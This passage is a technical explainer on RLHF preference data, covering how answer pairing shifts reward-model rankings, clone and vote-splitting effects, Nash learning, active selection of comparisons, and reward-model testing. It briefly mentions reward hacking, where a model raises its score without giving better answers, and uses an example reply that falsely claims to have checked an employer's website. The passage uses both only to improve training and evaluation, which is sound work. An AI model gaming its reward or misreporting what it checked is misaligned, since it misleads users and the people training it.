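A developer could settle much of this by training two reward models on the same number of human judgments, one with engineered answers and one without, and using each to train a policy. People who hadn't taken part in the training would then judge the policies' answers. Zhang and colleagues didn't run this test, and they expect the best evidence to come from later work that uses their dataset.

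In the meantime, a mixture is safer. For the cover letter, a developer could show two answers from the current policy, one from the same model after an instruction to give a different kind of feedback, and a policy answer edited to mention the misspelled name. The developer should record how it produced each answer. If annotators often choose the instructed or edited answers, the policy is probably missing something that people want. If they almost never do, and those answers look reasonable, the developer can replace most of them with ordinary samples.

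## Choosing pairs when people disagree

Showing people varied answers reveals where they disagree. A single reward model gives each answer one score for everybody, so training it resolves these disagreements in a way that depends partly on which answers the developer pairs.

Suppose the assistant can respond to the cover letter in three ways. Answer A lists the faults bluntly, answer B lists the same faults gently, and answer C is mostly praise with a hint that something is wrong. Sixty percent of people rank A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over C over A. So A beats each of the other answers 60% of the time, and B always beats C.

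If annotators see only A and B, the reward model scores A higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.4 points. If the policy also produces enough copies of C, the reward model scores B higher than A, even though no one's preferences have changed.

### Ranking by average win rate

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theorem behind this reversal. A Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by average win rate if it can give each answer any score, it has unlimited comparisons, and both answers in each pair are drawn independently from the same pool. An answer's average win rate is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random rival from the pool. The Borda rule ranks election candidates in the same way, by giving a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

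The reason lies in how the scores fit the data. If $D(z)$ is the share of answer $z$ in the pool and $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$, then the best-fitting scores satisfy

$$\sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_z D(z)\,P(y \succ z)$$

The left side is the average win rate that the scores predict for $y$, and the right side is its average win rate. The left side rises with $r(y)$. Every answer faces the same rivals in the same proportions, so an answer with a higher average win rate always gets a higher score.

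Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the shares of A, B and C in the pool, and count an answer that meets itself as a tie, worth 0.5. The average win rates are

$$W(A) = 0.5a + 0.6b + 0.6c, \qquad W(B) = 0.4a + 0.5b + 1.0c$$

Subtracting, and using $a + b = 1 - c$, gives

$$W(B) - W(A) = 0.4c - 0.1(a+b) = 0.5c - 0.1$$

B therefore overtakes A once C makes up more than a fifth of the pool. The table shows the rates when A and B are equally common.

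| Share of C | A | B | C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.0% | 45.0% | – | A |
| 10% | 55.5% | 50.5% | 23.0% | A |
| 20% | 56.0% | 56.0% | 26.0% | A and B tie |
| 33% | 56.7% | 63.3% | 30.0% | B |
| 50% | 57.5% | 72.5% | 35.0% | B |

No set of three scores can match all three percentages. When each answer makes up a third of the pool, the best fit puts B about 0.3 points ahead of A, so it predicts that A beats B 42% of the time, while the true figure is 60%. Training then magnifies the gap. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, ideal optimization multiplies the ratio of B to A by about 21. If annotators had seen only A and B, it would have multiplied the ratio of A to B by about 58.

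B may well be the better choice. Nobody ranks it last, and Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule favors broadly acceptable answers over answers that a narrower majority prefers. Critics of the rule reply that it rewards blandness. Comparisons with C also provide some relevant information, since they show that 40% of people prefer near-empty praise to the blunt list. But how often the policy generated C isn't evidence of what people want, and it shouldn't decide between A and B.

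Many developers collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority verdict. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward model then follows a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many rivals each one beats by majority vote. A beats both of its rivals, so it comes first whatever the share of C. But the reward model never learns that 40% of people like A least.

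Even the weakest guarantee can fail in real reward models, because they score answers through shared features. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model built on a fixed set of features can score one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. The model has to fit all the comparisons with the same few parameters, and the comparisons that most influence the fit may reverse the order of those two scores.

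### Control of the agenda

Voting theorists have long known that whoever chooses the options can influence the result without changing any votes. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example much like the one above, in which standard RLHF ranks one option over another but stops doing so when a third is added.

An election has a fixed list of candidates. In RLHF, annotators see only samples from an endless set of possible answers, often to prompts that somebody picked by hand, as Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*. They consider dishonest voting by individual annotators a less pressing concern when there are so many alternatives, but that reasoning doesn't apply to the person or program that picks the samples.

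The closest parallel in voting theory is strategic nomination, which means entering extra candidates to change who wins. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) studies voting rules that resist it and notes that it could easily happen with AI, since anyone can copy an answer or a whole model and alter it slightly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists vulnerability to clones among the problems that alignment inherits from voting. The problem can arise without bad intent, because language models produce near-copies all the time.

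### Near-copies of an answer

Suppose a pool contains nine answers of types A and B and one of type C. C's share is 10%, so A ranks first. Adding two paraphrases of C raises its share to 3 in 12, or 25%, and B then ranks first, even though the developer has learned nothing new about anyone's preferences.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward learning has this weakness in general. They call a method robust to approximate clones if adding an answer close enough to an existing one barely changes the existing scores, and the two similar answers get almost the same score. Standard reward learning fails this test even when the data match people's true preferences exactly, because the shift in scores doesn't always shrink to zero as the new answer gets closer to the existing one.

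In an experiment to see the effect in a trained model, GPT-4o mini wrote many answers to the prompt "Describe Paris" and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model trained on their comparisons scored descriptions about romance highest on average. When the comparisons included extra near-copies of answers, the resulting reward model scored descriptions about art highest.

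Their remedy is to represent the answers as points in space, using a language model's numerical embeddings, and weight each answer by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. In one illustration, the space is a square with answers at three corners, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. After they add a near-copy of the third answer, the first two have weights of 0.34 and 0.24, and the third and its copy share the remaining 0.42. In the Paris test, the weighted method gave each topic about the same average score with and without the near-copies.

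With the weights, C still affects whether A or B wins, but the effect depends on how much of the space C occupies instead of how often the policy generates it. If A, B and C each occupy a third of the space, B wins however many times C appears. Halpern and colleagues point out that, in general, the developer no longer has to detect duplicates but does have to decide when two answers count as close. That choice also affects the scores, but at least the developer makes it once and can write it down.

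Nobody knows how often near-copies cause trouble in practice. Procaccia and colleagues say their test shows only that near-copies can cause trouble, and that ordinary descriptions of Paris would probably be less sharply divided by topic than those in the test. Their theory also assumes that every pair is compared many times, but most answers in real datasets appear only once. The researchers suggest grouping similar answers and treating each group as one alternative.

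### From two answers to four

Near-copies can also hurt the answers they resemble if annotators pick a favorite from a longer list. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) showed this with a single prompt asking whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give a short correct answer, and GPT-4 tended to add background. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, favoring an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time.

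The researchers built two training sets of 800 queries. In one, each query came with one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. In the other, each came with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The simulated annotators picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both sets. The reward model trained on pairs also chose the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. But the one trained on sets of four chose it in fewer than half, and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher than GPT-4's.

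The cause is vote splitting. With more than two answers, the standard formula makes each answer's chance of being the favorite proportional to $e^{r}$. In a pair, the informative answer wins 70% to 30%, which puts it ahead by ln(70/30), or 0.85 points. In a set of four, the three informative answers split the 70%, so each wins about 23%, while the concise answer still wins 30%. The best fit therefore puts the concise answer ahead of each by ln(30/23.3), or 0.25 points.

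The formula assumes that adding an option never changes the ratio between the chances of the others, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (the IIA of the title). Xu and colleagues illustrate the mistake with pets. If people are evenly divided between "dog" and "cat", adding "feline" as a third option should split the cat lovers and leave "dog" at 50%. Under the formula, each option would get a third.

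The problem gets worse when the policy is already good. In one of their simulations, 60% of people prefer one type of answer, and the starting policy gives that type 80% of the time. Most lists then contain several answers of the popular type, which split the votes of the people who prefer it. By their analysis, with just four answers per query, training pushes the policy almost entirely toward the type that only 40% prefer.

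Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice into several pairs, but warn that this may also be flawed. It is flawed if the developer records only that the chosen answer beat each of the others. In 100 queries, the 70 informative winners each beat one concise answer, but the 30 concise winners each beat three informative ones. The concise answer therefore wins 90 of the 160 pairs that compare the two styles, or 56%, and still gets the higher score. Asking annotators to rank all four answers fixes this, because every query then yields three such pairs whichever answer wins. Showing two answers at a time also fixes it.

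### How much people can lose

Rankings don't reveal how strongly people feel, so a reward model can match them well and still leave people worse off. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss with an idea from voting theory that Dai and Fleisig had proposed adapting to RLHF. Each person gives every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between two answers by a Bradley–Terry model of their own:

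$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma\big(\eta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big)$$

Here $\eta$ measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. If someone comparing the best possible answer with the worst picks the worst 1% of the time, $\eta$ is ln 99, or about 4.6. A training method's distortion is the highest average utility any permitted policy could give people, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means the method's policy is always as good as the best permitted one, and a distortion of 2 means its average utility could be as low as half of the best.

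Some distortion is unavoidable when each person makes one comparison. Suppose 19% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 81% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The special answer has more than twice the average utility of any other. But the 81% choose it fairly often, because they hardly care, and the 19% choose it nearly always. With $\eta$ at 4.6, it wins half of its comparisons, and so does every other answer. No method could pick it out. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion in the worst such case is

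$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is about 2.34 here.

Standard RLHF does worse. Its distortion without a limit on drift from the reference policy is at most the square of this figure (5.5), and for large $\eta$ it is at least about twice the unavoidable minimum. When drift is limited, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\eta$.

This can happen when most of the comparisons involve an answer that the policy can't give. Let F be an excellent answer from a stronger model, and let D and E be answers the policy gives. Ninety percent of people value D at 0.2, E at 0 and F at 1. The other 10% value E at 1 and both D and F at 0. D has the higher average utility (0.18 against 0.10) and beats E 64% of the time. But if F makes up 90% of the pool and D and E 5% each, the scores of D and E depend mostly on comparisons with F. E beats F 10.8% of the time, because 10%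 of people strongly prefer it, while D beats F only 7.2% of the time. E therefore gets the higher score, and a policy that can't move as far as F moves toward E.

Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the reference policy itself, as they often do.

### Pairs drawn in a correlated way

So far, the developer has drawn the two answers in a pair independently, so every answer is compared with the same mix of other answers. Many real systems don't draw them independently. They may pair each new version of a model with the previous one, or strong models with other strong models. Gölz and colleagues prove that with such pairing, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit, whatever the value of $\eta$.

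This can happen in a chain of comparisons. The table gives the utility of six answers to each of three equally large groups, and the score each answer gets if annotators compare only neighbors in the chain, with $\eta = 4.6$.

| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
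| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.77 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |

At each of the first four steps, two groups gain a little and one loses a lot. Average utility stays the same, but the new answer beats the previous one 61% of the time and scores 0.44 points higher. Answer 6 is useless to everyone and loses to answer 5 in 80% of comparisons, but its score is only 1.38 points lower, so it still scores higher than answer 1. If the drift limit leaves only answers 1 and 6 within the policy's reach, training favors answer 6. A longer chain would widen the gap, and a few direct comparisons of answers 1 and 6 wouldn't outweigh many comparisons along the chain.

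Gölz and colleagues have the same worry about how unevenly Arena pairs models. The site's reweighting should correct much of this unevenness, but the ranking still depends on which models are listed, including near-copies of the same model.

### Nash learning from human feedback

One alternative is to stop compressing preferences into a single score. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to predict who wins each pair, then looks for a policy that no rival policy can beat:

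$$\pi^\star \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

$P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a random person prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. In the cover letter example, A beats each rival 60% of the time, so the method always gives A, whether C makes up 1% of the pool or 90%. When preferences form a cycle, as they do among answers 1, 2 and 3 in the table, no answer beats all the others, and the method gives each one a third of the time. Voting theorists call this method maximal lotteries.

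Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum, and the argument is short. The curve $\sigma$ is steepest at zero, where its slope is $L = 1/4$. Its average slope between 0 and $\eta$ is a smaller number, $\ell$. For any two policies with average utilities $U$ and $U'$, it follows that

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \eta\,(L\,U - \ell\,U')$$

The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted rival, including the one with the highest average utility. When $\pi'$ is that rival, the left side is therefore at least zero, so $U'/U$ is at most $L/\ell$. $L/\ell$ is the formula given above, which equals 2.34 when $\eta$ is 4.6.

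The proof doesn't use how often annotators saw each pair. Each pair has its own win rate, and showing the pair more often only makes the estimate of that rate more precise. RLHF uses the same judgments to fit scores that can't all be right, and where the errors fall depends on which pairs are most common.

The proof of this robustness assumes that every pair has some chance of appearing and that there is enough data on each. If annotators almost never see A next to B, the preference model has little data for predicting which one they would prefer. Nash learning also can't select an answer that nobody sampled. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies of an answer don't affect Nash learning's result, but approximate copies can, however close they are.

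Some readers will also dislike giving everyone A when 40% of people like it least. But the method partly accounts for how strongly people feel, because people with weak preferences choose less consistently. If the 60% valued A only 0.1 more than B, they would choose A 61% of the time, and B would win overall.

There is some evidence that the method works in practice. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, reports a text summarization experiment in which a model trained this way beat the same model trained with RLHF 59.8% of the time. But developers have to optimize a policy against an opponent, which is harder than maximizing a score.

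### Groups, repeated questions and better pairs

A 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, disputes Gölz and colleagues' case against RLHF.

Other researchers study how to get below the unavoidable minimum, which applies when each person makes one comparison and everyone gets the same policy. Halpern and colleagues survey results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the kinds of people and how common each kind is. A developer can then optimize for average utility or for a fairer goal. These results give a developer with a fixed budget a reason to ask fewer people more questions about the same prompt, as long as the group remains representative. The time an annotator takes to decide may also indicate how strongly they feel.

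The other option is to give different users different answers. If a user's settings or history show whether they want bluntness, the assistant can give A to the 60% and B to the 40%. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the Nash guarantee to every group on a list the developer draws up in advance, even when the groups overlap. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. In the worst-off group, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. When almost everyone in a group has the same favorite and the policy can give it, distortion approaches 1. When knowing a person's group doesn't help predict their preferences, the earlier minimum distortion still applies.

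Brodkey and colleagues also compare two ways of choosing pairs. The first draws both answers at random. The second draws one answer from the current policy and the other at random from the remaining answers, so most comparisons involve an answer the policy is likely to give. For $m$ possible answers, the number of comparisons their guarantee requires grows with $m(m-1)/2$ under the first method and with $m-1$ under the second. With ten answers, those factors are 45 and 9, so the second method needs about a fifth as many comparisons. Under both methods, the guarantee requires more comparisons for smaller groups. A group that makes up 5% of users needs about ten times as many in total as one that makes up half.

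## Spending a limited labeling budget

A developer who samples 20 answers to each of 10,000 prompts has 1.9 million possible pairs of answers to the same prompt. At $1 per judgment, the low end of Lambert's estimate, $5,000 pays for judgments on 5,000 pairs. The developer can choose those pairs at random or use active learning, in which a program picks the pairs that should improve the reward model most.

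### How the selection rules work

Suppose the developer trains four reward models on the same judgments from different random starting points. Each one predicts the chance that the first answer in a pair beats the second.

| Candidate pair | Four predictions | Disagreement | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar compliments | 51%, 51%, 51%, 51% | 0 | 0 bits |
| A correction and a compliment | 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 0.25 | 0.53 bits |
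| Useful advice and an insult | 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 0 | 0 bits |

The simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the pairs for which the models' average prediction is closest to 50%. It barely distinguishes the first two rows. But all four models predict that the compliments are about equally good, so labeling that pair would change little, whereas a label on the correction would be strong evidence against two of the models.

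A disagreement rule picks only the correction. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) gives a common version of it: if a share $p$ of the models favors the first answer, disagreement is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when the models split evenly. An information rule also uses how confident each model is:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

Here $p_k$ is the prediction of model $k$, $\bar p$ is the average of all $K$ predictions, and $H$ is entropy, which is 1 bit for a coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. For the correction, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so a label should supply about 0.53 bits of information.

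These rules score every pair separately, so they may pick 500 nearly identical ones. Variety rules favor pairs that differ from the ones already judged, and some methods combine variety with uncertainty. Difficulty rules use the gap between the two answers' scores, and researchers disagree about whether a small gap or a large one is better.

Any of these rules can also change which models' answers people see. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) plots how often each of seven selection methods picks answers from each model in its pool. Other developers should check this too, because the mix of answers in the pool can reverse a ranking.

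### The disagreement rule of 2017

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a disagreement rule for the Atari games and for simulated robots:

1. Train three reward models, each on a random resample of the comparisons collected so far.
2. Draw ten times as many pairs of video clips as people will judge.
3. Have each reward model predict which clip in each pair a person would prefer.
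4. Show people the pairs on which the predictions vary most.
5. Add their judgments to the collection and repeat as the program learns.

The researchers compared this rule with random choice, using 700 simulated judgments for each robot task and 5,500 for each game, and found that the rule made performance worse in some tasks. They called the rule a crude approximation and said they would ideally choose queries by the expected value of the information. A later dissertation, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, tested several explanations for the mixed results and found that whether active selection beats random choice depends heavily on the environment and the task.

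### A rule that stops when the winner is clear

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that many existing rules reduce uncertainty that doesn't matter. If the goal is to predict which answer wins, the developer can stop asking about a pair once the margin of error on its score difference excludes zero. Their practical rule picks the pair with the largest value of

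$$D(z) - |\hat r(z)|$$

where $\hat r(z)$ is the estimated score difference for pair $z$ and $D(z)$ is its margin of error. The result is how much the margin must shrink before the winner is clear.

| Candidate pair | Estimated difference | Margin of error | Still to resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful advice and an insult | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| A blunt list and a gentle list | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
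| Two similar compliments | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A rule based only on the margin of error would pick the insult, uncertainty sampling would pick the compliments, and Zhao and Jun's rule picks the two lists.

They prove that the savings can be large. In their example, $d$ unrelated pairs all have a true difference of 1, except one with a small difference $\varepsilon$. A rule based on margins alone keeps collecting labels for every pair until the hardest one is settled, so the number of labels it needs grows with $d/\varepsilon^2$. Under the new rule, the number grows with $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. For ten pairs and a small difference of 0.1, these expressions equal 1,000 and 110, before constants and logarithms.

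They tested the rule on HH-RLHF, with a small scoring layer on top of a fixed language model. Averaged over 50 runs, reward models trained on the rule's selections predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those trained on random selections or on the selections of four other rules. One of those, D-optimal design, which aims to reduce uncertainty about the whole reward model, did well early and then stalled. Uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. When the reward models picked the best of eight new answers, the new rule again did better on average, though some differences were within the margin of error.

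Zhao and Jun leave open how such gains affect the trained assistant. Their goal is also narrower than what training requires. In the table, the advice scores between 1 and 5 points higher than the insult, which is enough to identify the winner. But with $\beta$ at 1, ideal optimization would multiply the ratio of advice to insults by anywhere from 2.7 to 148, depending on the exact gap.

### Whether selection beats random choice today

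*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that active selection offers little or no benefit over random choice when a modern language model trains with DPO on its own fresh answers. The paper argues that active selection has little to add because these models learned a great deal in pretraining and already supply a rich pool of answers. It tested only one active selection rule, on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

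Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, got a better result by choosing which prompts need outside judgment. Their system samples 20 answers to each prompt, and each of several reward models picks the best one. The system requests an outside label when the picks are scattered and uses the reward models to supply the label when the picks are concentrated.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, AERO won 15.3% of comparisons on a standard test, after adjusting for length, using 31,500 outside labels. SEA, an earlier active method, won 14.2% with 45,300 labels, and ordinary online DPO won 12.9% with 64,000. No method was clearly best on a small Llama model. To check that the votes mattered, Singhal and colleagues also chose the same share of prompts for outside labeling at random. This version did worse at every label budget they compared.

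The outside labels came from another reward model whose labels are always consistent, so the study doesn't show how well the method works with labels from people. The evidence supports trying active selection, but not assuming it will save half the labeling budget.

### Easy or hard comparisons

Many studies of difficulty start with comparisons that people or models have already labeled and test which ones are best to train on. Choosing among labeled comparisons saves computing time rather than annotators' time, but developers could use the results to decide what to label next.

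In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) favor hard pairs, in which the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers is small. They argue that DPO adjusts a model in proportion to $\sigma(-\text{gap})$, other things being equal. That factor is 0.5 for a gap of zero and 0.05 for a gap of 3, so a near-tie produces a training step about ten times as large as a pair with a gap of 3. In their experiments, training on the hardest 10% of the data beat training on the full dataset in more than two-thirds of cases.

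Their ranking also puts pairs with a negative gap first, meaning the scoring model prefers the answer that the label rejects. Some of these pairs expose a mistake in the model, and others have the wrong label.

Other studies favor large gaps. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, got more accurate reward models by keeping pairs with large, consistent differences. *Less is More* (2025) also selects for large gaps, to limit the damage from noisy data. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), dropping difficult examples improved four models on two datasets, while changing the order of the examples made little difference. Difficult examples did more harm on the dataset known to contain more labeling errors. The paper also found that a model's capacity determines how much difficulty it can handle.

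Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, select prompts instead of pairs. They favor prompts where a model's answers vary widely in quality, such as a request for help with hacking, over prompts like "Are you an AI assistant?", where the answers are all similar. Training on the 10% of prompts with the most variation worked better than training on all of them. Measuring this variation requires no human labels, so selecting prompts this way could also reduce how much people have to judge.

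Labeling errors, imperfect scores and differences between models make these results hard to compare. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, ICLR 2026) isolates the effect of difficulty by treating a reward model's scores as the truth, so that each pair's true score gap is known. Easier pairs gave better results for reward models, DPO and reinforcement learning, especially with smaller base models. The advantage persisted when the researchers added noise to the score estimates. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the compute.

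A short calculation helps explain why. Suppose a reward model has to learn the weight of one trait, the true weight is 1, and the answers in a pair differ by $x$ units of that trait. The statistical information one label gives about the weight is

$$x^2\,\sigma(x)\,\sigma(-x)$$

For $x = 0.2$, this is 0.01, because the label is almost a coin flip. It peaks at 0.44 when $x$ is about 2.4 and falls to 0.09 at $x = 6$, where the label is easy to predict. The larger training steps that Qi and colleagues point to don't help much if near-ties push the model in opposite directions about equally often.

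The study by Wibisono and colleagues is the best evidence on the dispute, and it supports using pairs with clear differences for general training. Pairs that are hard to judge are still needed where close calls matter, such as when a question could come from a burglar or from someone locked out.

### Mistakes that all the reward models share

Reward models don't disagree when they are all confidently wrong in the same way. Suppose one reply falsely claims to have checked the employer's website and another is honest. All four models give the false reply a 95% chance of winning, but informed annotators would prefer the honest one 90% of the time. The vote is 4 to 0, so both disagreement and expected information are zero. If 0.2% of the 1.9 million pairs are like this, the pool contains 3,800 of them. But if at least 5,000 other pairs produce some disagreement, those will use up the whole budget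 and none of the 3,800 will be labeled.

These pairs are among the most instructive in the pool. The average loss on a label would be about 2.7, compared with 0.69 for a pair where the models give each option a 50% chance. Uncertainty sampling also skips them, as does Zhao and Jun's rule if the estimated margin of error is small.

AERO could make such a mistake worse. When the votes are concentrated, it picks the pair on which the reward models are most confident and trains the assistant on their label, which here favors the false claim. Singhal and colleagues train only the assistant on these labels, so the reward models don't learn from their own guesses.

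Building the reward models on different language models should help, since Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit values from the language model they start with. But it won't help if all the reward models were trained on the same judgments that favored confident answers.

### Disagreement among people treated as noise

AERO also discards pairs when the reward models' predictions are too close to even, roughly between 29% and 71%. It would therefore discard the choice between the blunt and gentle lists of faults, on which people split 60 to 40. Singhal and colleagues call such pairs intrinsically ambiguous, but each person in that example has a definite preference. Turning the filter off made little difference in their test, so a developer may lose little by omitting it.

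Filtering comparisons by annotator agreement has a similar effect. Suppose a collection has 800 comparisons about editing, on which 95% of people agree, and 200 about grief, each pairing a secular reply with a religious one. Sixty percent of people prefer the secular reply 90% of the time, and the other 40% prefer the religious reply 90% of the time, so the secular reply wins 58% of the time overall. The developer asks three random people about each comparison and keeps only unanimous verdicts.

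| | Editing | Grief |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons before the filter | 800 | 200 |
| Chance of a unanimous verdict | 86% | 27% |
| Comparisons after the filter | 686 | 54 |
| Share won by the more popular answer, before | 95% | 58% |
| Share won by the more popular answer, after | almost 100% | 72% |

Judgments about grief fall from 20% of the collection to 7%, and the remaining ones overstate the majority's lead. The secular reply's Bradley–Terry advantage triples, from 0.32 to 0.97 points. A stricter rule that kept only pairs on which at least 75% of a large panel agreed would leave the reward model with no judgments about grief.

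Some split votes are noise, and the developer can identify them by asking the same people again. In this example, a person would repeat their choice 82% of the time, compared with 50% if they were guessing. Comparisons where people stick to their choices but disagree with each other belong in a separate collection, with a record of who chose what.

### Choosing prompts for the training run

The developer also has to pick prompts for the reinforcement learning step. These prompts need no human labels, but they determine where the reward model's strengths and mistakes affect the assistant.

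*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon tried different prompts with the same reward model in the last stage of training a 106-billion-parameter model. Amazon considered prompts from three public preference datasets and ignored the human labels. An unfiltered set from HH-RLHF made the model noticeably worse at coding and following instructions. Prompts from HelpSteer3 were more varied, but the reward model had trouble scoring the answers, and the trained model got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions.

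The team chose 75,815 HH-RLHF prompts after removing examples whose original answers were missing, empty or otherwise defective. The model's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on a test of difficult user requests and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The other monitored scores moved by at most 1.3 points. Prompts that Anthropic's crowd workers wrote by 2022 helped shape a model in 2026, largely because an existing reward model could score the answers reliably.

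Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also select prompts to limit reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without giving better answers. Their method, Pre-PPO, picks inherently challenging prompts, which they found less prone to hacking. They also train first on math and code, where programs can check answers against known solutions, and this order significantly improved results.

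Both teams sensibly avoid prompts on which a high score means little, but this can leave out whole subjects. Chang and colleagues excluded instruction-following and agent tasks from this stage because the reward model couldn't score them reliably. They had already trained those skills in earlier stages with other rewards. A developer without such stages would have to improve the reward model first.

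### Learning how much each source should count

A developer with comparisons from a mix of users, contractors, websites and AI judges can use a program to set how much each one counts. Driss, Frick and colleagues, several of whom work at Arena, describe a way to do this in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026). They give every comparison a weight and choose a small, trusted target set. They then train a reward model, calculate how a slight increase in each weight would have changed the model's loss on the target set, adjust the weights and repeat.

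They started with 155,577 votes from Arena and used math, science and coding comparisons as the target. Weighting reduced the loss on new comparisons of that kind from 0.663 to 0.557. Always predicting 50% would give a loss of 0.693. When they added votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or attackers, weighting undid the damage in almost all cases. Adding 110,000 AI labels to 45,000 human votes improved on the human votes alone only after they weighted the mixture.

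Whoever chooses the target set therefore also determines the weights. In one experiment, 250 target comparisons were enough to guide the weights on more than 33,000 others. The crude reward model in the earlier example detects only warmth, and its data has 90 comparisons from casual chat and 10 from requests for criticism. If the target set is half chat and half criticism, the best weights count each criticism comparison nine times as much as each chat comparison, and the bonus for warmth falls from 2.2 points to zero. If the target set is all chat, the criticism comparisons get zero weight and the bonus grows.

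### Reserving a random share

A developer who uses active selection should still spend part of the budget on pairs drawn at random, before any filter runs. The table shows the effect of doing so with 5,000 judgments, assuming 0.2% of pairs contain the false claim that all four reward models overrate. The last column gives the 95% margin of error when the developer estimates a reward model's accuracy from random judgments kept out of its training, assuming the model is right 70% of the time.

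| Random share | Random judgments | Expected false-claim pairs | Chance of at least one | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% | No estimate |
| 5% | 250 | 0.5 | 39% | ±5.7 points |
| 10% | 500 | 1 | 63% | ±4.0 points |
| 20% | 1,000 | 2 | 86% | ±2.8 points |

One or two examples won't correct the reward model, but when people reject one of its confident predictions, the developer learns where to collect more. The randomly sampled examples also keep contested topics in their original proportions. The developer can use them as a target set for weighting instead of picking one by hand, and can set some aside for later audits.

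If an actively chosen judgment is worth two random ones, reserving 10% of the budget for random selection reduces the budget's value by 5%. If active selection is no better than random choice, the reserve doesn't reduce it at all. Between 10% and 20% is a reasonable starting point, with more for a new product whose faults nobody knows yet.

A random share of this size is still far too small to catch very rare behavior, so it can't replace a red team.

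## Testing a reward model for behaviors it never saw judged

Developers usually test a reward model by setting aside a random share of their comparisons before training, then checking how often the model picks the answer that annotators preferred. This shows how well the model learned the kind of material they collected. It reveals little about behaviors missing from that material, because the test comparisons come from the same dataset as the training comparisons.

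Suppose a test has 1,000 comparisons, and in 40 of them one answer falsely claims to have checked something. The reward model is right on half of these 40, which is no better than guessing, and on 95% of the other 960. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.04 \times 50\% + 0.96 \times 95\% = 93.2\%$$

Suppose a reward model ranks 95% of pairs correctly, except that it is right only half the time on pairs with false claims. If those pairs make up 4% of the test, the model scores 93.2%. The fault lowers the score by 1.8 points, barely more than the test's margin of error of about 1.6. If false claims later appear in 40% of the pairs the model has to rank, its accuracy falls to 77%. If the developer had collected no false claims, the test would contain none either, and the model would score 95% despite the fault.

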